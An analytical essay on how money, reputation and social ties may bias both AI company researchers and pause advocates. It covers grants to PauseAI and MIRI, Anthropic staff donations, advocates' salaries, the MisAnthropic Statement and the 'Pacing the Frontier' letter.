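Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. A separate organisation, PauseAI, coordinates campaigners in more than 15 countries and has spent less than $600,000 since 2023. It warned this summer that its money would run out in October. It needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. Coefficient says that in 2025 it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people.

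These figures show that large funders have little appetite for protest, but they don't show why. Tallinn's grants are a useful test because he invested in Anthropic. If his shares had turned him against stopping AI, he should also avoid researchers who want to stop it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists these sums:

| Group | Recommended in 2025 | Part conditional on matching donations |
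|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's group | $2.04 million | $0.50 million |
| MIRI | $1.61 million | $1.39 million |
| Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems | $1.13 million | $0.93 million |
| AI Safety Camp, which Ellen has helped run | $0.20 million | $0.11 million |
| Any PauseAI group | None listed | None |

Applicants could choose matching in return for a better score, so the conditions aren't a sign of reluctance. Tallinn was evidently willing to pay people who want AI development to stop and people who attack Anthropic. He leaves much of the judgement to outside recommenders, although he decides how far to defer to each and can adjust the final amounts. Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead MIRI, were recommenders that year, but nearly all of MIRI's money came from a track that neither of them sat on.

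Elmore's account of her fundraising is mixed. She has named the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Future of Life Institute among her backers, and said that her group wasn't unusually short of money for its age. But an appeal by PauseAI US on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations, had the heading "SFF main round did us dirty!" Tallinn has said that the Future of Life Institute's policy on investing in AI resembles his own.

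Funders may simply think that protest doesn't work. PauseAI lists the objections it hears most: public opinion has little effect on decisions like this, nobody can build a strong enough movement in time, a mass movement might turn against AI in general, and a pause is unachievable anyway. It replies that politicians who already agree need voters behind them before they can act, and cites a member of the European Parliament who told it so. The law also bars Good Ventures, as a private foundation, from funding political campaigns and leaves it little room to support lobbying.

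The company that runs Tallinn's fund may also decline a grant if it believes the potential harm outweighs the benefits, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). In disputed cases it consults nine outside organisations, whose opinions aren't binding. The four it names include the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, which were all on Tallinn's list of grantees in 2025. An applicant turned down after such a review could reasonably wonder whether rivals for the same money had opposed it, but couldn't check, because only the fund's staff and donors see each organisation's response.

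If owning AI shares explained the refusals to fund protest, donors without such shares should be more willing to fund it. There is little sign of this. PauseAI's $600,000 was the total from all its donors. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, but the grantees it names are policy and research organisations.

So doubts about effectiveness explain the record of Tallinn's fund better than his investments do. Coefficient's case is harder to explain, since it has stopped funding MIRI as well as refusing PauseAI US, and its staff have closer ties to Anthropic. Both explanations could also be true at once. Kunda would expect people's wishes to affect how they read the evidence on an open question like whether protest works, so a grantmaker with friends at Anthropic could sincerely find the case for protest weak. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that somebody should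 at least try this sort of advocacy, if only to learn how easily the public could be mobilised, and a small grant would have been one way to find out.

### Donations from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's employees may soon give more to the field than Tallinn does, especially because the company adds its own shares to many of their pledges. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* predicts that Coefficient, a favourite of Anthropic's executives, will be one of the two main channels for the new money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that it was natural for philanthropy to help create safeguards for AI, because with companies "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". The Next Web pointed out that the money comes from the same few companies whether founders, employees or the companies themselves donate it.

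Most of this money hasn't arrived yet because of the lock-ups. There seems to be no public total for what employees have given to safety organisations so far. Transformer found from election records that they had donated $401,250 to four politicians' campaigns by March. In July the company itself announced a second gift of $20 million to Public First Action, which promotes AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). The two gifts total more than 65 times the money PauseAI has had available since it was founded.

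Donations on this scale could change the field even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose an organisation that tests models and a protest group each have $1 million a year, and Anthropic's staff give $5 million to the testers and $50,000 to the protesters. Neither group changes its views, but the testers now have nearly six times as much money as the protesters. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* considers the objection that Anthropic's staff disagree among themselves and that some may even fund pause-related work. It replies that the effect requires only that their preferences converge, and that a shared employer, social circle and set of advisers make this likely.

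The conflict is strongest for organisations that check Anthropic's work. The company's new scaling policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in it. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits best placed to act as reviewers.

Some of those nonprofits have adopted rules, and others hadn't published any when Transformer asked in March. METR said it accepted nothing from AI companies, their executives or anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and was usually stricter in practice. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses personal donations from staff at frontier companies, though Transformer's main funder is Coefficient. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, takes money from the companies. The Center for AI Safety, MIRI and FAR.AI had no published policy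 on gifts from company employees. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* limits revenue from commercial AI developers, and from charities acting for them, to 10% of its total, but an employee's personal gift might not count toward that limit.

These rules mostly don't cover people who own shares in an AI company but don't work there. Tallinn's 2025 round included recommended grants of $548,000 to METR and $783,000 to Tarbell.

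## The charge against pause advocates

Pause advocates seldom own shares in AI companies, but they have donors, jobs and reputations. A critic can therefore turn the argument against company researchers around:

1. Pause advocates' income, standing and identity depend on people seeing AI as an emergency.
2. A large stake tends to bias people's judgement when the evidence is ambiguous.
3. The evidence on whether to pause is ambiguous.
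4. Pause advocates support a pause.
5. Their support is therefore partly a product of the stake.

Anyone who uses the second and third steps against company staff also has to accept them against pause advocates, because the experiments on assigned roles apply to campaigners as well as employees.

The fourth step is true of pause advocates by definition, whereas many company researchers turned out not to oppose a pause. But this doesn't help the critic much, because pause groups attract people who already want a pause, and that could explain all the agreement inside them.

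The first step is where most of the disagreement lies, and income is the easiest part of it to check.

### Salaries at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The best-known argument about advocates' pay started with an essay that doesn't mention pay. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Mechanize founders Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence, and compared its method to theology. A reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, where many of the comments were about motives.

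One commenter thought the essay's arguments were reasonable but found it hard to read them in good faith because Mechanize's long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. The commenter would have found the same arguments easier to take seriously from researchers or philosophers who didn't run such a company.

Another commenter replied that the same logic applies to pause advocates. MIRI pays Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and Soares about $235,000, and its donations would probably dry up if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low. The commenter thought the two men might even have a stronger financial motive than Mechanize's founders, because the founders could use their technical skills in safety work if they changed their minds, while nobody else would pay for Yudkowsky and Soares's experience. The commenter didn't believe that money had shaped either side's views, and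 mentioned the salaries to show how easy this kind of accusation is to make.

Several people disputed the claim about Soares's and Yudkowsky's job prospects. Soares was a software engineer at Microsoft and Google before he joined MIRI, and could probably return to the industry after a few weeks of study. His salary is below the starting pay on OpenAI's Preparedness team, even without counting equity, and a former MIRI intern reported that they had earned almost as much as he does. Yudkowsky's prospects are harder to judge, because his value to an employer would lie mostly in his writing and influence. One commenter claimed that the pair's endorsement would be worth billions of dollars to an AI company, largely because it would attract talented staff, but another called that close to nonsense.

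If these replies are right, being alarmed about AI costs the two men money. But another commenter pointed out that a better-paid alternative only matters for people who could get one, and that few employers outside AI pay interns at a rate of more than $200,000 a year. Both camps earn well because wealthy people think AI is important. The commenter argued that the bigger contrast is with people who hold equally strong views about malaria or factory farming.

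An advocate's financial incentive is the difference between her present income and what she would earn if she changed her mind. Suppose Nadia, a hypothetical campaigner, earns $90,000 a year running a pause group. If she could earn $300,000 as a software engineer, keeping her position costs her $210,000 a year. If her best alternative pays $60,000, she gains $30,000 a year by keeping it. Soares appears to be giving up income, as in the first case, and Yudkowsky may be too. Nobody knows how many other campaigners are, but few can have joined for the money, because PauseAI's total spending since 2023 is about what MIRI pays Yudkowsky in a year.

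The first step also conflates alarm about AI with support for a pause, although donors give far more money to people who are alarmed than to people who advocate a pause. A researcher who opposes a pause but thinks AI could kill everyone can apply for a share of the hundreds of millions of dollars that Coefficient gives to technical safety work, which Nadia mostly can't do. Money might therefore help explain why people keep thinking AI is an emergency, but it doesn't explain well why some of them conclude that a pause is the answer.

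### The gift to Yudkowsky and MIRI's changes of mission

Some commenters believed that a donor had asked MIRI to pay Yudkowsky a high salary so that he could afford to declare AI risk unimportant and close the institute. Yudkowsky corrected them, explaining that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency that had risen in value, and that it hadn't come through MIRI. As he understood it, the donor partly wanted to give him enough savings, after years of low pay, to feel freer to say what he thought or change his mind.

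A gift of this kind reduces a conflict of interest much as paying a company's safety staff in cash does, because the recipient keeps the money whatever he says afterwards. Yudkowsky still has a conflict, since he could lose his salary. The salary may also harm his cause even if it doesn't affect his judgement. One commenter thought that people who would otherwise support AI safety might trust him less when they heard the figure.

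Yudkowsky also answered the claim that he would be out of a job if he changed his mind, pointing to two times he had sharply changed MIRI's mission. In 2001, when MIRI was called the Singularity Institute, its main financial supporter expected it to build advanced AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky realised that making such an AI safe might require separate work, and told the supporter so. In the early 2020s he announced that technical safety research would not be finished in time, and MIRI turned mainly to warning the public. He concluded that he would probably survive a third change.

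The first episode is fairly good evidence that he will tell a funder something unwelcome. But both changes made him more worried about AI, and the critic had asked what would happen if he became less worried. One defender thought that donors might give more if he called extinction unlikely and moved to a subtler problem, such as whether AI systems would respect human rights in a million years. That seems unlikely for donors who give because they expect extinction soon.

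### Barnett's defence

Barnett said in the discussion that money was more likely to have influenced him than Yudkowsky, because he stood to profit far more. One commenter had guessed that he would become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. But Barnett denied that money explained his views. He said he had expressed scepticism about AI risk and proposals for a pause in hundreds of comments, messages and conversations since at least 2023, and remembered no plan to start an AI company until very shortly before he co-founded one. He added that someone who wanted to get rich could have kept quiet about his opinions, or founded a company that presented itself as safe while doing the same research. He also said that writing essays took time away from building Mechanize, which would affect his wealth much more than the essays would.

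A commenter replied that these points show he isn't lying, but that motivated reasoning is mostly self-deception. People will give up a lot to keep a consistent story about who they are. This is a good reply, and it applies equally to Yudkowsky, who was writing about technological doom and salvation on mailing lists as a teenager. Both men held their views before they could profit much from them, so money is unlikely to have created those views. But money or standing could still have made either man slower to give them up.

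The commenter who had first questioned Mechanize's motives was astonished by Yudkowsky's salary and granted it was a fair point, but still thought the founders of an AI company had stronger financial incentives. Another participant regretted that far more comments were about money than about whether the essay was right.

### Reputation, friendship and years of work

Most advocates probably have more reputation than money at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares put their prediction in the title of their book, so they could hardly soften it without publicly disowning the book. Any author who has made a bold claim faces this problem, but events put unusually little pressure on people who warn of extinction to revise their view. If they are right, nobody will be left to give them credit, and if AI hasn't killed anyone by a given year, the danger may still lie ahead.

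Barnett and colleagues similarly complained that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee today's language models, or how easily developers would make them behave in a friendly way, but have always maintained that new evidence fits their theory. A commenter on the Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* answered that some of the arguments have to rely on logic, because dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems are much more capable. If so, the advocates could be right, but little evidence would correct them if they were wrong. The Mechanize founders' own position is also hard to refute. They expect developers to notice faults and fix them, as happened with cars and planes, and they could keep expecting this after almost any failure short of a catastrophe.

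An advocate's friends, partner and employer may all belong to the same movement. The blogger titotal, a critic of effective altruism who doubts that AI threatens humanity, thinks this makes it hard for members to be fair to a position such as "my heroes are foolish and all my friends should be fired". Zarkesh described a similar difficulty inside Anthropic. Hostility between the camps can add to the difficulty, because it is harder to join people after insulting them in public. One person who respected people on both sides saw "bad blood" in the Mechanize essay, and another blamed Yudkowsky for treating those who disagree with contempt.

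The time advocates have already spent on the cause can also bias them. Yudkowsky has worked on AI risk for more than two decades. He can't get those years back whether or not he is right, so they shouldn't affect what he believes now, but it would be painful to decide that he had spent them on a mistake. Younger campaigners who left university or a well-paid job for the cause face the same pressure to a lesser degree.

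Hardly anyone wants to believe that their children will die in an AI catastrophe. An employee of an AI company who decides that things will probably go well gets a belief that both suits her career and comforts her, while the belief that suits a pause advocate is frightening. Some people do find meaning in an approaching apocalypse, and one Forum commenter mentioned the appeal of millennialism, the expectation that the world is about to be transformed. But the ordinary desire for good news should limit how far an advocate's reasoning drifts towards alarm, and it doesn't keep company staff from drifting towards optimism.

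### Motivation gaps

Even if no advocate's judgement were biased, the public could get a misleading impression of the arguments. titotal imagines a school-leaver called Emily who comes across the case for AI doom in polished articles and videos by full-time researchers. She wants to be fair, so she looks for the other side and finds mostly jokes and insults. The researchers have a ready answer to every objection she brings them. Emily decides that the critics have no case and chooses a career in AI policy.

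According to titotal, she overlooks a motivation gap. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has an excellent reason to spend years arguing about it, while sceptics have a reason to work on something else. In 2024 titotal estimated AI safety funding at about half a billion dollars, found almost no organisations devoted to scepticism, and had earned nothing from writing numerous sceptical articles. The critics who persist are often angry at the movement, dislike its leaders or enjoy mocking it, and their writing suffers as a result.

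Suppose 1,000 people look into the question and 100 of them become alarmed. If 20 of the alarmed people and nine of the other 900 write about it, 69% of the writers are alarmed, compared with 10% of everyone who looked. This selection effect would occur even if nobody were paid.

titotal doesn't conclude that the less motivated side is right. The people who warned about damage to the ozone layer cared more than those who shrugged, and they were correct. The essay's advice to readers is to imagine how strong the weaker side's case would be if it also had a hundred full-time advocates. One of titotal's readers doubted that motivation explains so much, because careful researchers and people who write insults are different sorts of people, and much of the early work on these risks cost its authors money and status.

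Another way to close the gap is to ask people who didn't choose the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute paid superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to study the risk from AI, whatever they already thought about it. According to titotal, they gave a much lower estimate than people in the effective altruism movement. However, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Plenty of people whose income doesn't depend on being alarmed about AI are therefore alarmed, though neither exercise shows how many of them want a pause.

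The gap is probably narrower now than in 2024. titotal predicted that AI companies might start paying for scepticism once regulation threatened their profits, and Johnston found industry insiders promoting attacks on people who warn about AI. Opponents of a pause who work at AI companies also have plenty of motivation. The debate is missing people who find the subject uninteresting, and perhaps patients who would suffer from a delay but have never heard of the proposal.

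### The statement calling Anthropic unsafe

Critics could also suspect advocates of helping one AI company against another. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the dangers, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the signatories as a rare coalition.

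The signatories include Soares, Elmore and PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, along with Nobel laureates and several of the world's leading mathematicians, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The text doesn't ask for a pause, so a signature is little evidence of whether someone wants one. It does count against the claim, which Johnston found among critics on Twitter, that people who warn about AI are trying to entrench Anthropic's power.

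A few signatories run technology businesses that might gain if customers or regulators trusted Anthropic less. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and now leads another called River AI. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, and say they singled Anthropic out because it alone presents itself as a safety company. That difference is real, but criticism of Anthropic can still help its competitors.

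Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has the best-documented ties to other AI companies. He began advising xAI on safety in 2023 and later also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels the data that companies use to train models. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported that Hendrycks said at the time of the Scale AI appointment that he held no equity and that the new role paid $12 a year, compared with $1 from xAI. A Singapore government profile, SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), gives the same terms for his xAI role.

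On the day the statement appeared, Hendrycks spoke at the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit. According to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, the moderator said Hendrycks had advised several AI companies on safety until hours earlier, so he was presumably still advising them while his organisation prepared the statement.

On those terms, Hendrycks had practically no money to gain from damaging Anthropic. He may have had other interests, such as loyalty to people he had worked with or access to their companies, and Goldman described him as close to Musk. But at the summit he also called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Under his proposal, companies could keep selling access to their existing models and building narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The pause would also bind xAI, and a company that is behind would lose its chance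 to catch up. Someone acting for Anthropic's rivals would have done better to attack Anthropic without calling for a pause.

Hendrycks had a clearer financial conflict in 2024, when he helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. He had invested in Gray Swan AI, which develops tools for auditing AI models, and critics pointed out that the bill would require companies to use such tools. He replied that he would give up his investment and continue as an unpaid adviser. The case shows that people who call for regulation can profit from it. It gives less reason to suspect people who call for a pause, because a company that sells audits does better when there are new models to audit.

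Some of the suspicion is about timing. Marcus had accused Anthropic of timing its talk of a pause to suit its listing, and he then signed a statement that the Center timed for the same listing. Releasing it then was an obvious way to get attention, and the shares still closed their first day well above the offer price. A company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

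The truth of the Center's three main accusations doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and it wouldn't change if Musk had written the statement himself. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center accuses Anthropic of promoting self-improving AI to investors while warning about it, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. Readers can check the first two accusations against the company's filing and its scaling policy.

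### How far the two charges are symmetrical

The two charges assume the same psychology but involve very different sums of money. Thirty years of Yudkowsky's present salary would come to $18 million, less than a thousandth of the average Anthropic founder's $20 billion. Even if the founders give away 80% of their shares, each would keep more than 200 times that $18 million. The difference is much smaller for mid-level engineers at Anthropic, who earn a little over twice what Soares does, before counting their shares.

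Measuring in dollars exaggerates the inequality, however, because each extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. One Forum commenter used the common assumption that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of what a person spends. On that assumption, a campaigner whose spending falls from $80,000 a year to $40,000 loses as much wellbeing as an executive whose spending falls from $8 million to $4 million. A campaigner with no savings and few other job offers could therefore feel more financial pressure than a safety researcher who has already sold some shares. The campaigner would still have far less power than a founder, who can decide whether to train the next model.

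An advocate's interest is easier to predict than a shareholder's, which varies with the kind of pause. An advocate's standing nearly always depends on people continuing to take the danger seriously. That gives her a reason to dismiss reassuring evidence, and perhaps to reject compromises such as pacing, which might satisfy the public and leave her movement with less to campaign for. But her interest doesn't favour a pause over every other response to the danger, and if she has technical skills, she could probably earn more at the companies she criticises.

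The stakes also differ in kind. Company researchers have money, jobs and colleagues at stake, while advocates' main stakes are reputation and belonging, which nobody can add up or declare in a filing. But an advocate's side is usually obvious. Listeners know what the head of PauseAI US wants before she speaks, but they may not know that a "safety researcher" owns shares in the company under discussion. Hendrycks is an exception among advocates, because his nonprofit title doesn't reveal his work for AI companies. At the DealBook Summit, the moderator was the one who mentioned it.

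## How to detect whether a stake has shaped a view

According to both charges, a stake has changed what people believe about pausing AI. But an outsider can usually observe only that people who share a stake also share an opinion, which can happen without anyone changing their mind. For example, two companies might each employ 30 safety researchers, 27 of whom doubt that a coordinated pause could work.

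| | Company A: think it could work | Company A: doubt it | Company B: think it could work | Company B: doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 10 | 27 | 15 | 15 |
| Changed their minds | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Left | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Still there | 3 | 27 | 3 | 27 |

A survey of current staff at Company A and Company B would find that 90% at each doubt the case for a pause, but it wouldn't show why. At Company A the cause was selection, since doubters were more eager to join and most of the people who believed in a pause eventually left. At Company B, 12 people who had believed in a pause came to doubt it, so the cause was influence.

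Even at Company B, the stake may not be what changed people's minds, since the 12 could have learned something outsiders don't know. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers anonymously for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found a similar divide. Those at frontier AI companies mostly saw a clear path to AI systems that could automate AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The interviewees offered three explanations. A former company researcher thought insiders had watched progress at first hand and seen many objections turn out to be false. Others said "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

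Academics aren't a neutral baseline either. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that people in universities can't discuss such things for fear of losing funding, and a PhD student said anyone who raised them risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If they are right, pressure on academics may explain some of the gap.

### Views before and after taking the stake

If we know what someone believed before she had a stake, selection can't explain a later change. This is why it matters that Barnett and Yudkowsky held their views before they could profit much from them. But a stake can also stop someone from changing her mind when she should, so a consistent record doesn't show that the stake had no effect.

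To detect whether a stake has shaped a researcher's view, we need to compare her with similar researchers who didn't take the stake. Suppose Ruth put the chance that a coordinated pause could work at 60% before she joined her company, and at 45% two years later. Over the same period, similar researchers outside the company went from 60% to 50%, perhaps because talks with China had gone badly. Events probably explain ten points of Ruth's 15-point drop, which leaves five to be explained by her shares, her colleagues and whatever she learned at work. If the outside researchers had instead risen to 80% while Ruth stayed at 60%, she would look more biased, because the gap between her and them would be 20 points instead of five.

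Carlsmith is a good candidate for this comparison because he published so much before he joined Anthropic. In November 2025 he supported the right kind of global prohibition on superintelligence, but hadn't signed the public statement calling for one. By July 2026 he had signed a much milder letter from AI company employees, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the signatories in *Pacing the Frontier*. This could reflect a drift towards his employer's position, but someone can sign a mild letter without giving up a stronger view. The letter also didn't exist before he joined, so nobody can know whether he would have signed it then. A fair comparison would need his answers to the same question at both times, which public statements rarely provide.

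It is also hard to decide when a stake begins. A researcher who hopes for a job at an AI company may start to see its point of view a year before she applies.

### People who leave

Critics often treat people who have left a company as the best witnesses, because they no longer depend on it for a salary. Jacob Coxon is an unusually strong example because he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. In his post announcing the resignation, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

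He gave up money he could have had by waiting eight weeks, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. Axios contrasted him with researchers who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. He also admitted that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, although this made his story less dramatic. He worried that the pressure to race would make it do so in future.

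Coxon still has a stake because he owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and criticism that hurt only Anthropic might help OpenAI. But his main warning was about everyone who builds AI, and if governments acted on it, his OpenAI shares would probably lose value too. He also said that fear of OpenAI inside the industry sometimes seemed excessive. That opinion suits his interests as a shareholder, though Zarkesh said much the same about Anthropic's staff.

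One could also reply that he had little to lose after four months' work. An employee who joined in 2022 might have to give up many millions of dollars in unvested shares to leave. If large holdings keep people in their jobs, the public will hear mostly from former employees who had smaller ones, and will learn little from them about the people whom money affects most.

People who disagree with a company are also more likely to quit, so those who leave would differ from those who stay even if nobody's shares had affected their judgement. Coxon, for example, signed the July letter under his own name weeks before he resigned, so he was already publicly worried. The four former company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views on whether there was a clear path to automating AI research, which puts them somewhere between the current employees and the academics. Leaving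 may have freed them from a bias, or the doubters may have been the ones who left.

Someone who changes their mind after leaving an employer is more informative. Zarkesh did, and he recognised his own motivated reasoning only after he left. But people who leave also acquire new stakes, which may include a new employer, a book to sell, or a reputation as the person who told the truth.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

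Some people who left OpenAI could not speak freely. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested, which for many was worth more than everything else they owned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, refused. He said he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

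After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company told former employees that it would not do so, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise it. The exceptions were people whose agreements also bound OpenAI not to criticise them.

A threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out. Before May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who said nothing critical might have been content, or might have been protecting their savings, so any count of critics among former staff in those years would have been too low.

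The change also affected Coxon. Under the old terms, a former OpenAI employee who publicly accused the whole industry of endangering everyone might have risked his OpenAI shares.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" cost its signatories

If someone says something that could cost them money, their stake is a poor explanation for why they said it. The largest apparent example in this dispute is *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of 28 July 2026. A copy that akrolsmir made on the letter's first day lists 1,134 signatories, including Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the total reached 1,224 within a day or so.

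Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reprinted the full letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

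The signatories wanted governments to have the means to slow AI down, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. Nolan wrote in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that no company had to slow down for the moment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

Their own comments were more varied. Dean Ball of OpenAI didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to plan for the possibility. A colleague was "not in favor of stopping". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and Leo Gao wrote that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Mowshowitz admired the wording because people could sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or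 whether the time to act had come. Soares called it decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it was still "softpedaling". He particularly disliked the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought presented AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care.

The signatories seem to have risked very little by signing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees were publicly agreeing with their employers, although one OpenAI signatory expected to annoy followers who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Preparing to slow down costs a shareholder much less than slowing down, and one more signature hardly changes what governments do. The signatories also described each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which may well be true but is also the companies' main reason for not stopping.

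Staff at Google and Meta may have taken a slightly larger risk, since Mowshowitz mentions no endorsement from either company, but senior people there had signed. The following table combines the first-day totals with estimates Andrew Trask made that evening from LinkedIn headcounts.

| Employer | Signatories on the first-day copy | Estimated share of staff who had signed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
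| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% (of Google DeepMind's staff) |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's, even though their wealth depends most heavily on AI models. This counts against the crudest version of the charge, that employees with shares will resist any talk of slowing down, but it doesn't distinguish between subtler versions. Anthropic has always recruited people who worry about AI, and its chief executive had signed, either of which could help explain the difference. A believer in regulatory capture would add that a leading company might gain from rules that slow everyone down.

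Readers can also infer little about safety researchers from the signatures, because the list includes recruiters, salespeople and data centre engineers as well as the heads of several safety teams. Most employees hadn't signed by the first evening, which could mean that they disagreed, hadn't heard about it or were busy.

Carroll's and Gao's comments are better evidence than their signatures, because the comments went beyond anything their employer had endorsed. An employee would be speaking more clearly against her interest if she called for her own company to stop regardless of what its rivals did, but the letter gave nobody an opportunity to say that.

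### Signing without a name

Of the first-day signatories, 267 (24%) withheld their names. If people conceal their opinions because they fear their employer, they should be franker when they are anonymous. This seems to fit an earlier letter, from June 2024, in which 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for a right to warn the public about the dangers of AI. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Two years later, when OpenAI supported a letter, many of its employees signed by name, including its chief scientist and its head of safety.

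The two letters asked for different things, though, and the first came only weeks after the row about OpenAI's exit agreements. People may also sign anonymously for reasons unrelated to their current employer, such as disliking publicity, fearing harassment, or not wanting a future employer to find their name on a political petition. The copy lists an employer even for anonymous signatories, so anyone could check whether those at some companies were more likely to hide their names. A higher rate of anonymity at Google or Meta than at OpenAI would suggest that an employer's endorsement affected whether people signed by name.

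A proper experiment would ask two randomly chosen groups of employees the same question and require only one group to give their names. If 30% of the anonymous group said their company should stop training new models, and only 10% of the named group did, then about two-thirds of the supporters in the named group hid their view out of fear or tact.

Asking researchers for their views anonymously can reveal only what they are hiding. A researcher engaged in motivated reasoning believes what she says, so she will give the same biased answer with or without her name on it.

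### Equal scrutiny of welcome and unwelcome evidence

Motivated reasoning should be visible in how someone treats evidence. Two large surveys of AI researchers can help check for it, because each suits a different side. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers what one thing worried them most about AI for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and 3% prioritized existential risks.

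Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers thought funders connected with effective altruism might have influenced how the first survey framed its questions. That concern is reasonable, especially since the survey's published version names Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as its funders. But critics who raise it should also ask who paid for the second survey, and whether a question about people's single greatest worry can measure how seriously they take their other worries. Pause advocates who criticize the second survey for that question should examine the first survey's wording just as closely. Grace and colleagues themselves found that wording greatly affected their estimates of when machines would outperform people at every task. One version of the question gave a date 17 years away and another gave one 34 years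 away.

The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Someone who uses either result to dismiss the other has probably not examined both carefully.

Uneven scrutiny isn't always a sign of bias, however. Someone with good reason to think a treaty would fail can reasonably look harder at a study that concludes it would work. To find out whether a stake makes scrutiny more uneven, an experimenter could show people a study's methods with one of two opposite results, chosen at random, and ask them to rate the methods. Nearly everyone would probably rate the methods higher when they liked the result, so the experimenter would need to check whether shareholders favoured the convenient result by more than people with similar opinions and no shares did.

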